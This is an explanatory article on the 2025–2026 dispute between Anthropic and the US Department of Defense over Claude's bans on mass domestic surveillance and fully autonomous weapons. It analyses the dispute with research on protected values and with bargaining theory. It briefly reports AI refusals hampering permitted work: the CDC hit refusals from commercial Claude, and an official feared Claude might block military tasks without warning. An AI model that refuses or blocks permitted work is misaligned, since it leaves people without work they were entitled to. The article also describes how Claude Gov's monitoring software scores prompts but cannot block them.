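# Safety red lines as protected values in negotiations between AI developers and governments

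## Red lines, protected values and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In negotiations between AI developers and governments, a red line is a use or contract term that one party declares it will not accept, whatever the other side offers. The best-known case began in late 2025, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, held that no supplier may limit what the military lawfully does. Neither side gave way, and in early 2026 the Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from covered defence work. The two sides were still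 in court at the end of 2026.

Anthropic said its two safeguards had been the central issue in the talks for months, according to Michigan Public's *Deadline looms as Anthropic rejects Pentagon demands it remove AI safeguards* (2026). A larger contract would not have met that objection. Psychologists have studied how people respond when asked to trade away a protected value, and economists have studied how a refusal to trade affects a negotiation. Both bodies of work help explain why the talks failed, though neither grew out of disputes between companies and states.

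### How a developer limits what a customer does

A developer can restrict the use of a model in roughly three ways, which Judge Rita Lin set out for Claude in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It can train the model, which shapes how the model behaves and which requests it declines. It can add software safeguards around the model that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. It can also have customers agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

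National security customers get a separate version, Claude Gov, with much weaker controls. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it running. The usage policy for this work was also looser than the commercial one. It allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two bans were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

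An all-lawful-purposes clause removes the promises and lets the government use the model for anything the law permits. The government's own lawyers make the first judgement of what is legal. The supplier would have no contractual ground to object to a legal use, even one it found abhorrent. The clause does not by itself change how the model behaves, which is a separate source of friction. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

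Anthropic's chief executive pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the government may now buy detailed records of where Americans go, what they read online and whom they associate with, all without a warrant. A powerful model could combine these records into a picture of any person's life, and do so for the whole population at once. Anthropic's policy would forbid this use, whereas an all-lawful-purposes clause would allow it for as long as it remains legal.

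### Values that people will not trade

People will give up most things they care about if they are offered enough in return. A homeowner who loves her house may turn down three offers and accept a fourth at twice the market value. Her attachment is a strong preference, because a large enough benefit outweighs it.

A protected value is one that its holder refuses to trade for other goods, especially money. The term comes from the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997); the psychologist Philip Tetlock uses "sacred values" to mean much the same. A citizen who will not sell her vote at any price holds a protected value. Baron and Spranca explain such values as rules about actions rather than consequences, and they derived several predictions from this. If they are right, the citizen will think it wrong to sell even one vote, and not much worse to sell ten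 (quantity insensitivity). She will care that she herself does not sell, even if the buyer then buys a vote from someone else (agent relativity). She will regard refusing as a moral duty. An offer will make her angry, and she may engage in wishful thinking by persuading herself that refusing has no downside. In five experimental studies, each of these traits was correlated with unwillingness to trade. Because the results are correlations, they are better evidence of what protected values look like than of what produces them.

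A taboo trade-off is an exchange of a protected value for money or another ordinary good, such as when a parent offers a teacher $500 for a better exam grade. A teacher who would have listened to an argument about the marking may well end the conversation after such an offer.

Baron and Spranca noted that protected values cause problems for government agencies, which usually look for the best balance of costs and benefits. But they were writing about the values of individuals. A company or ministry cannot feel outrage, and its public statements may be meant to satisfy lawyers, employees, voters or customers as well as to express moral conviction. The claim that Anthropic or the Pentagon holds a protected value is therefore an inference from its conduct.

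### What each side could do without the other

In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is the best it can do without a deal with this counterpart. The bargaining set is the set of deals that both parties prefer to no deal. Suppose a cyclist would rather keep an old bicycle than sell it for less than $100, and a buyer can get a similar one elsewhere for $150. Every price between those figures is in the bargaining set, and the two haggle over which one to settle on. If the buyer can get a similar bicycle elsewhere for $80, the set is empty and they make no deal.

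A red line rules out every deal that contains a certain term, at any price. Anthropic ruled out any contract that permitted the two uses, and the Pentagon ruled out any contract that let a supplier forbid a lawful use. If both positions were absolute, no amount of money could have produced an agreement.

Anthropic could do without the contract. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or less than one per cent of the company's annual revenue, which Michigan Public put at $14 billion. The threat of the designation was more serious because it also put Anthropic's business with other companies at risk. But O'Brien (2026) observed in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* that if the company had given in, it might have lost the trust of the industry, especially of the engineers who had joined it for its promises about safety.

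Officials gave differing accounts of how easily the Pentagon could replace Claude. A senior administration official conceded that replacing it quickly would be hard because rival models were "just behind" in specialised government work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic directly that he had many other vendors. These statements could both be true if the Pentagon would struggle to replace Claude in the following weeks but could do so within a year.

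### Timeline

This account of events up to March 2026 follows the facts recorded by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, except where another source is cited.

- July 2025: The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- Autumn 2025: During talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions, and Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two.
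- 9 January 2026: Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo ordering "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause or face penalties.
- 26 February: Amodei refused in a public statement.
- 27 February: President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation.
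- 3 March: Hegseth made the designation formal.
- 4 March: Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been trading draft contract language with Amodei since December, wrote to him that "we are very close here".
- 5 March: Amodei announced a court challenge and argued that the designation reached only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*.
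- 9 March: Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, under separate statutes, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
- 8 April: The federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case.
- 27 August: Judge Lin, in California, ruled the government's measures unlawful.
- 3 September: A top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, as reported by Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.
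- 11 September: The Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude, by the account of Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.
- 25 September: The appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
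- 13 October: Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, as described by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.
- 20 November: The petition was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.
- Early December: No decision on the petition had come to light, and the designation that the appeals court upheld remained in force.

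The judges disagreed about what prompted the designation. The Washington court attributed it to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses, in an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to punish a critic. This difference matters for any lesson about red lines because, if Judge Lin is right, Anthropic might have lost only the contract had it refused more quietly.

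### The case each side made

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two red lines. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that where it was legal, this was only because the law had not caught up with AI. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly practical. He accepted that they might eventually be critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve them. The second line could therefore change as the technology and its safeguards improve, whereas the first rests on a principle.

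He also said that military decisions belonged to the Department, that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, in which case Anthropic would help with the handover. Some unexpected support came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who called the red lines reasonable, as O'Brien reported. Shanahan had led Project Maven, the drone-imagery programme that Google abandoned after staff protests in 2018.

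The Pentagon's central argument was about authority. "Legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user," a senior official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public. On this view, elected leaders and the officers under them, not a software company, answer for how the country fights. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. Three days later he wrote that the demand for access for every lawful purpose "has never wavered and will never waver". The Pentagon was also defending a red line, in terms as absolute as Anthropic's.

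The senior administration official who spoke to Axios also raised a practical objection, saying that both forbidden categories contained considerable grey area and that the military could not negotiate each use or risk having Claude block a task without warning. The official complained that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a defence software firm, whether Claude had been used in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with partners beyond routine technical matters. Whichever account is correct, a commander wants to know before an operation whether a tool will be available.

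The two sides sounded closer on the two uses than their quarrel suggests. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right about the law, an all-lawful-purposes clause already ruled out such surveillance, and an explicit ban would have restricted the Pentagon little further. But Amodei's example was the bulk purchase of personal data, which is legal and which the clause would therefore have allowed. The two men seem to have meant different things by "mass surveillance".

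Anthropic may have treated its red lines as less absolute in negotiations than in public. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it could phone them in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. He took this to mean that Anthropic was claiming a role in the military chain of decision. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, Anthropic was then prepared to consider exceptions to a line it later publicly described as a matter of conscience.

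## How to tell a protected value from a strong preference or a bargaining position

A negotiator who says "never" may hold a protected value, have only a strong preference, or be bluffing. Psychologists test for protected values by asking whether any benefit would make a harmful act acceptable. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, gives the usual wording. Respondents read about a harmful act, such as felling an old-growth forest, and choose one of three answers: they do not oppose it, they would accept it if the benefits were great enough, or they would not accept it however great the benefits. Only people who choose the last answer count as holding a protected value. About a third of the Northwestern University students surveyed for the paper chose it for abortion.

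The traits that Baron and Spranca predicted offer further clues. Suppose a family refuses to sell a field that contains its ancestors' graves. If the family were holding out for money, it would sell a small corner for less than the whole field. If it has a protected value, it will think selling the corner is just as wrong. It will refuse to sign even if the state is certain to seize the land anyway, and it will think other families ought to refuse too. It may also insist that the town can always build somewhere else. None of these signs is conclusive, because a shrewd seller could imitate all of them.

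Hardly anyone lives by the absolute answer literally. Iliev and colleagues give the example of a parent who says they would do anything for their child, but would not break into a closed pharmacy and risk jail to get a thermometer. Researchers have therefore tested whether people stand by the answer when pressed.

### How well professed values withstand questioning

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) reports seven experiments, beginning with Leshner's interviews of 50 students about 13 acts, which ranged from buying clothes made by child workers to removing dying patients' organs without consent. The students gave an absolute answer, that no benefit could justify the act, 57 per cent of the time. Leshner then asked them to imagine a benefit that would make each of these acts acceptable. They managed to in about half the cases, but withdrew only about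 10 per cent of their absolute answers.

A later online experiment with 63 people included a comparison group. Some participants wrote down possible benefits for half of the issues and then answered all the questions again. Absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on the issues they had thought about, but went from 46 to 47 per cent on the other issues, so people seem to look for exceptions only when asked.

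Baron and Leshner also varied the size of the risk. They asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included allergic reactions and the extinction of wild species. Some participants said they would accept the wheat only if it did no harm, and others said they would not accept it even then. The researchers counted both answers as protected values. The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

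| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Participants who had ruled out any harm still approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases when the risk was tiny. They might have treated one in ten million as zero, so Baron and Leshner ran another experiment in which they also varied the amount of harm. Participants with protected values became less willing to accept an act as the number of harmful occurrences rose from 1 to 125, and the change was about as large for values they did not protect. This contradicts the prediction that people with protected values ignore quantity.

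The results gave more support to the prediction about denial. When two protected government programmes competed for money, participants said in 23 per cent of cases that such choices "can always be avoided", compared with 12 per cent for programmes they did not protect. Yet in about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected programmes, they did not think it immoral to cut either one.

Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That is a little too sweeping, since most of the students' absolute answers survived the interviews. A separate group, offered a long list of qualified answers, still said in 38 per cent of cases that they could imagine no situation in which the act would be acceptable. Baron and Leshner also warned that people exaggerate at the start of a negotiation, so "nonnegotiable" demands may be easier to shift than the values in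 their experiments.

Some evidence suggests that protected values are firmer than ordinary ones. Many people choose differently when a researcher describes the same outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved, which psychologists call a framing effect. Tanner and Medin's *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004) reports a test for this effect on 78 students, who chose between acting and doing nothing in each of four environmental problems. One option had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same average result.

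The choices of students with few protected values depended on whether the problems described gains or losses. When the problems described gains, 69 per cent chose to act if acting was the safe option and 13 per cent if it was the gamble. When the problems described losses, the figures were 31 and 69 per cent. Students with many protected values mostly chose to act under either description (68 and 64 per cent), and often explained that they had a duty to do so. So a protected value can require action as well as forbid it. But this comparison covered only 52 students in eight groups, which is too few to rule out a modest framing effect. Tanner and Medin also could not tell whether the difference came from the values themselves or from other traits of people who hold many of them.

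Other kinds of wording do matter. Iliev and colleagues describe experiments in which two of them, Sachdeva and Medin, asked some people whether one harmful act is less wrong than two, and others whether two are worse than one. Although the questions are logically equivalent, 38 per cent of people with protected values distinguished between one act and two when the question said "less wrong", and 84 per cent did when it said "worse". An interviewer can therefore make the same person look absolute or flexible. Iliev and colleagues do not conclude that protected values are a pose. They cite soldiers who throw themselves on grenades to save their friends, and other researchers have tested such values in field experiments in Israel, Palestine and Iran.

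### Whether people keep their principles when it costs them

A negotiator with a good outside option loses little by refusing a deal. *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people treat an issue as sacred only when they have such an option. In the study, 212 business students negotiated in pairs over logging on land that a Native American tribe held sacred, with one student representing the timber company and the other the tribe. Each pair had to agree how many of four groves the company would harvest, by what method, and how many educational facilities it would pay for.

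Before the meeting, some students wrote a passionate statement of the principles at stake, while the rest outlined their approach. Pairs that failed to agree would go to court, and the researchers also varied how likely the students thought they were to lose there. In some pairs both students believed they had a 25 per cent chance of losing, and in others both believed they had a 75 per cent chance.

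When both students had a strong case, 21 per cent of the pairs that had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The students who had written about principles also liked their opponents less and thought them less credible. When both had a weak case, none of the pairs that had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 8 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call an issue "pseudo-sacred" if people refuse on principle to trade it when their position is strong enough to let them, but trade it when they have to.

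The result is suggestive but fragile. Each group had only about 25 pairs, so 21 per cent means about five failed negotiations and 4 per cent means one. The students were taking a negotiation class, which may have made them keen to reach deals, and they were defending values the researchers had assigned. Both students in a pair always had equally good prospects in court, so the experiment cannot show whose outside option mattered.

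Another, more charitable explanation is that the students with weak cases gave way in order to protect as much of the forest as they could. If the tribe lost in court, the company could log all four groves, and a representative who gives up one grove to save three has not put a price on the forest. Tenbrunsel and colleagues recognise that having no deal can threaten a sacred value more than a concession does.

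Anthropic could easily afford to lose its Pentagon contract, so its willingness to walk away is weak evidence that its red lines were protected values. Its refusal under threat of the supply-chain risk designation is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because Anthropic may have expected to win in court or to gain customers by refusing.

### Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance

Amodei stated his red line on mass surveillance of Americans as a principle. He did not name any level of accuracy, oversight or payment that would make such surveillance acceptable. After listing the Pentagon's threats, he expressed his refusal as a moral obligation, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

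Anthropic's reported conduct in the talks fits this, because it was willing to compromise on a related use of Claude but not on the one it had ruled out. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which summarises articles in the *New York Times* and *The Atlantic*, says Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the government would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. The Pentagon refused.

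The company also seemed to care about whether it took part in the surveillance itself. Amodei promised to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, although that supplier might well allow the surveillance. This promise makes sense if Anthropic's rule was that it must not take part, but it would be strange if the company's only aim was to prevent the surveillance. Amodei may also have wanted to avoid disrupting military operations, as he said.

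He added that, as far as Anthropic knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of its models. Baron and Spranca would expect someone with a protected value to play down the drawbacks of keeping it, but the remark may also have been true.

Of the criteria for a protected value, the surveillance red line fits insensitivity to quantity least well. A person who thought it as wrong to spy on one American as on millions would not limit the ban to "mass" surveillance. Anthropic can answer that combining everyone's records is a different kind of act from investigating a suspect, but someone still has to decide where investigation ends and mass surveillance begins.

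On balance, Anthropic's red line on surveillance is closer to a protected value than any other position in this dispute. The main evidence against this is Under Secretary Emil Michael's account of a meeting at which Anthropic offered to consider exceptions by phone. His account would be strong evidence if the offer covered surveillance.

### Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons

The weapons line fails the "however great the benefits" test because Amodei based it on the unreliability of current models and the lack of "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He also offered joint research to help meet those conditions, which someone who thought the use wrong under all conditions would not do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic compared combat drones to self-driving cars, which are already safer than human drivers in some situations, and accepted that drones might one day be more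 precise than a human operator.

Amodei said that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. The weapons ban follows from this rule and a judgement about what current models can do. A larger contract would not have made Claude more reliable, so the Pentagon could not have met this objection by offering more money. Anthropic could therefore refuse every offer in 2026 and agree some years later, if models had become reliable enough, without having changed its principles.

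In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who had led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, criticised the line for being conditional. She pointed out that Amodei was open to weapons with less human supervision than the Pentagon's own policy requires, though she hoped she had misunderstood him. She also worried that companies' commitments "may change tomorrow based on criteria that are not self-evident". OpenAI had banned all military use of its models when she joined in 2021, and dropped the ban in 2024.

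The best reply is that a safety condition is different from a price. A surgeon who refuses to implant an untested device may use it after successful trials, and nobody would accuse her of abandoning her principles. If Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons because they would kill the wrong people, it should reconsider once they kill fewer of the wrong people than human operators do, because a permanent ban would then lead to more deaths.

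Anthropic also turned down a proposal that would have let it easily claim the condition was met. According to The Decoder, the company considered keeping its models in the cloud and out of the weapons during the talks, but rejected the idea because a drone can take instructions from a distant data centre.

The reply answers Shoker's objection to conditions in general, but not her worry about the criteria. Amodei's statement did not specify an error rate, a test or an outside judge. Anthropic would decide for itself when its models were reliable enough, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer. If the company published its criteria, others could see whether it had changed its mind because of the evidence or the money.

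### The Pentagon's refusal to let a supplier limit lawful use

Hegseth's language was at least as absolute as Amodei's, and some of the Pentagon's conduct matched it. If the Pentagon had as little interest in the two forbidden uses as its spokesman said, it was defending its authority to decide. Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but the Pentagon still would not accept the remaining two. That looks like insensitivity to quantity, because reducing the number of limits on lawful use did not make them acceptable to the Pentagon.

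A serious principle lies behind this position. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) notes the irony that Anthropic had helped persuade people that advanced AI was powerful enough to need strict controls, and officials now argued that something so powerful could not be left to a private company. An official who believes that only an elected government may decide how to use force could refuse a supplier's limit for the same kind of reason that a citizen refuses to sell her vote.

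Shoker offers more ordinary explanations. The two sides may have misunderstood each other, or they may have disagreed about how much human judgement an autonomous weapon needs. Or the Pentagon may have feared that accepting Anthropic's limits would weaken its position in a later dispute. This last motive is a calculation about future disadvantages, and a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh it.

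The Pentagon's record also suggests that it might accept some limits. By Amodei's account, its contracts with Anthropic had never included the two uses, so it had already worked under a supplier's restrictions. The Decoder, drawing on *The Atlantic*, describes draft contracts from the final talks in which the Pentagon made commitments but weakened them with phrases such as "as appropriate". On the last morning of the talks, Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was prepared to remove those phrases. A party that would not accept any limit would have had no reason to negotiate over its wording. This account reflects what Anthropic heard, and officials might describe the drafts differently.

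The talks then stuck because Michael wanted permission to collect and process commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories, according to *New York Times* reporting summarised by The Decoder. Wanting a particular capability is a preference, however strong. The Pentagon's position therefore seems to have combined a principle about who decides, a wish to analyse this data and a fear of setting a precedent. Its public statements presented only the principle as non-negotiable. Its private conduct is easier to explain as a strong preference and a bargaining position than as a protected value.

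### What it means for an organisation to hold such a value

Psychologists can sometimes check a person's values without asking about them. Iliev and colleagues showed people words in coloured type and asked them to name the colour. People who cared a great deal about abortion, on either side of the debate, took longer over words related to it, while others showed no delay. A company has no reaction time to measure and no private conviction that an observer could compare with its public statements. Its executives have both, but they may disagree with one another and can be replaced.

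Commentators have attributed Anthropic's stance to motives other than conviction. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) describes it as natural for such companies to "posture to gain consumer and buyer confidence". Small Wars Journal published a harsher criticism. Anthropic had agreed in December 2025 to let the Pentagon use its models for missile and cyber defence, and its models later supported the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. The article concluded that Anthropic's stance was "risk management" and not a coherent ethical framework.

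The criticism shows that Anthropic does not object to war, but the company may still be unwilling to trade away its two narrower bans, just as a person can refuse to sell her vote and still sell almost anything else. The suspicion of posturing is harder to answer, because a red line that attracts customers and engineers helps a company whether or not its leaders believe in it. Observers can learn more by asking who has the authority to change the rule and whether those people have kept it when giving way would have been more profitable.

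Humanitarian organisations have formal guidance on who can change a red line. The Centre of Competence on Humanitarian Negotiation (CCHN, 2024), founded by the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and three other organisations, publishes a field manual for aid workers who negotiate with armies, militias and local authorities. The manual separates the frontline negotiator from the "mandator", the part of the organisation's hierarchy that sets the aims and the red lines. The negotiator handles the relationship and looks for workable terms within those limits, and the mandator reviews the result. A negotiator who wants to cross a red line has to go back to the mandator.

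These negotiators usually have little power. *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes unarmed aid workers who rely on humanitarian principles and international law when facing armed groups that may care about neither. They often cannot compromise, because doing so might serve illegal ends or violate their principles, and one concession can lead to more. Tenbrunsel and colleagues' results suggest that people in such a weak position would trade. An organisation may still be able to keep its red lines by not letting its negotiators decide whether to trade them, though the manual describes how the system should work and does not prove that negotiators always follow it.

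Anthropic did not have this separation at the top. Amodei announced the red lines and also exchanged draft contract language with Michael. A humanitarian negotiator can truthfully tell a militia commander that the decision is not hers to make, but Amodei could hardly tell the Pentagon that. If Anthropic did offer to consider exceptions by phone, it was offering to revise its mandate case by case during operations. The Pentagon's arrangement was closer to the humanitarian one, since Michael was negotiating under Hegseth's "any lawful use" memo. But Hegseth had written that memo a few weeks before the deadline and could have changed it.

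## What a red line does to the set of possible deals

If a developer's refusal is genuine, it rules out some deals that money would otherwise have made acceptable. If it is a bluff, those deals are still possible, but the government may never find out. Economists have worked out the consequences of each case with models that treat a company or a state as a single bargainer with consistent aims, which simplifies both.

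### How two parties share the gain from a deal

In *The Bargaining Problem*, John Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect from a chance to trade. He assumed that they know each other's tastes and are equally skilled at bargaining. He measured each person's gain compared with making no deal, and set three conditions for a reasonable outcome. No other available deal should be better for both. If their situations are the same, they should gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a long list, they should still choose it after someone removes other deals.

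Only the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains meets all three conditions. Economists call this deal the Nash bargaining solution. When the parties can pay each other and value money alike, they pick the arrangement with the largest total gain and set the price so that each gets half. If they have 80 to share, for example, equal halves give a product of 1,600, while a split of 50 and 30 gives 1,500.

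Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four assumptions also singles out one solution, which is not always Nash's. Real negotiators may also differ in skill and know little about each other. But a red line mainly affects whether there is anything to share and how much, and neither depends on the rule for sharing it.

### A worked example

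Suppose, using invented figures, that a state wants to use a developer's AI model. Full use, for anything the law permits, is worth 150 to the state. Restricted use, which excludes one purpose the developer objects to, is worth 80. Supplying the model costs the developer 20 either way. Full use also has a moral cost of 50, meaning the developer would want at least 50 more to accept the purpose it objects to.

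If the developer has only a strong preference, full use creates a total gain of 150 − 20 − 50 = 80, and restricted use creates 80 − 20 = 60. The parties therefore agree on full use. At a price of 110, each gains 40, after subtracting the developer's moral cost.

If the developer has a protected value, it will not sell full use at any price. The parties can agree only on restricted use. At a price of 50, each gains 30. The state is 10 worse off than it would have been with the more flexible developer. In money alone, the red line costs the developer 60, since it earns 30 after costs instead of 90.

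An observer could not always tell the two developers apart. If the moral cost were 100, full use would create a total gain of only 30, so even the developer with a strong preference would choose restricted use, which creates a gain of 50. The two would differ only if the stakes rose, for example if an emergency made full use worth 300 to the state. The developer with a strong preference would then sell full use, but the one with a protected value would still refuse.

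Suppose the state has a protected value too, and will not sign any contract that limits lawful use. The developer has ruled out full use and the state has ruled out restricted use, so no deal exists at any price. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models negotiate, distinguishes this kind of impasse from one in which acceptable deals exist but at least one party can do as well or better elsewhere.

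A rival supplier can also cause an impasse by leaving no restricted deal that both sides would accept. Suppose restricted use creates a total gain of 60, and the state could gain 50 by going to a rival. The state will then accept no less than 50 from the developer. If the parties split the remaining 10 equally, the state gets 55 and the developer gets 5. Once the rival's offer is worth more than 60 to the state, no restricted deal can match it. A developer with only a strong preference for restricted use could keep the customer against better rival offers, because it could agree to full use, which creates 80.

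| Developer's position | State's alternative | Agreement | Price | State's gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | None | Full use | 110 | 40 | 40 |
| Protected value | None | Restricted use | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Protected value, and the state refuses any limit | None | No deal | – | 0 | 0 |
| Strong preference | Rival worth 50 | Full use | 85 | 65 | 15 |
| Protected value | Rival worth 50 | Restricted use | 25 | 55 | 5 |
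| Strong preference | Rival worth 70 | Full use | 75 | 75 | 5 |
| Protected value | Rival worth 70 | No deal; state uses the rival | – | 70 | 0 |

The state could also threaten the developer with a penalty. Suppose the state has no rival supplier to turn to, but can impose a loss of 40 on a developer that refuses to make a deal, without any loss to itself. The developer would then accept worse terms to avoid the penalty, and under Nash's rule the price of restricted use would fall from 50 to 30. But a developer with a protected value would still refuse full use. If the state insisted on full use anyway, it would impose the penalty and get nothing.

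These figures leave out the people on whom the state would use the model, so the deal with the largest total gain may not be the best one for the world.

### Preferences ordered like a dictionary

A developer with a protected value has what economists call lexicographic preferences. A dictionary sorts words by their first letter, and by their second only when the first is the same. Similarly, this developer first checks whether a deal respects its red line, and compares prices only among deals that do. In *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, Poliquin explains that nobody can draw a curve showing how much money would make up for a loss of the protected good, because no amount would.

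Strictly speaking, Nash's theory does not cover a developer with strictly lexicographic preferences. Nash assumed that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Suppose A is restricted use at a price of 60, B is restricted use at 50, and C is full use. This developer would prefer B to any gamble that included C, even if the chance of C were one in a billion. Economists can avoid the problem by excluding the forbidden deals and applying Nash's rule to the rest, as in the worked example. Zhu and colleagues do something similar by giving a deal-breaker a value of minus infinity.

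Many people are less strict, as Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment showed. Poliquin asked 76 people about five acts, such as dumping factory waste in a river, and then offered them trade-offs. When the trade-off specified figures, such as 100 jobs lost to save four species, participants gave up 17 per cent of their protected values. When they had to name the amount that would justify the harm, they gave up only 3 per cent. Poliquin suggests that the second task may have reminded them of their values, because its instructions offered "never" as an answer.

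A strictly lexicographic developer, one that ranks preventing a banned use above everything else, would have trouble selling anything to a military. Anthropic could not enforce its two bans, so every sale carried some risk that the Pentagon would break them. If Anthropic had held that ranking, it could not have signed even a contract that contained both bans. Its conduct better fits a rule about its own actions, which a company can keep with certainty whatever its customer does later.

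### When a bluff pays

In the worked example, a developer with a strong preference would lose by pretending that its refusal was absolute. If the state believed the claim, the two would agree on restricted use, and the developer would gain 30 instead of 40. The developer would do better to exaggerate its reluctance without saying "never". If it convinced the state that its moral cost was 60 instead of the true 50, they would still agree on full use, but at a price of 115, and the developer would gain 45.

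The calculation changes when the price is fixed. Suppose a procurement rule sets it at 60 for either kind of use, and the developer's moral cost is only 30. Full use then leaves the developer with 60 − 20 − 30 = 10 and the state with 90. Restricted use leaves the developer with 40 and the state with 20. If the state believes that the developer will never sell full use, it accepts restricted use, because 20 is better than nothing, and the developer gets 40 instead of 10.

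If the developer can back down without losing anything when the state doesn't believe its claim, it may as well bluff every time, so the state should ignore what it says. The claim is more credible if a failed bluff loses the contract. The developer would then be giving up a certain 10 for a chance of 40, which is worth doing only if the state is more than 25 per cent likely to believe the bluff.

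The developer's refusal can also backfire if the state believes it. If the state could gain 30 by dealing with a rival, it will do so, and the developer will lose a contract for full use that it would gladly have signed.

The reported dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over terms, not price, so it was closer to the fixed-price case, where a developer can gain by bluffing. But a bluff works only if the customer prefers a restricted model to none. The Pentagon said it did not, and then acted accordingly, so a bluff would have failed.

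### Commitment as a tactic

A negotiator who falsely says he will never accept a deal can make the claim true by binding himself to a large enough penalty for accepting. This is the main idea of Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), reprinted in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

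Schelling concluded that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". The buyer wins because he has given up the power to pay more. His commitment has to be visible to the seller and hard to undo, and even the bet could be undone if the seller paid the third person to cancel it.

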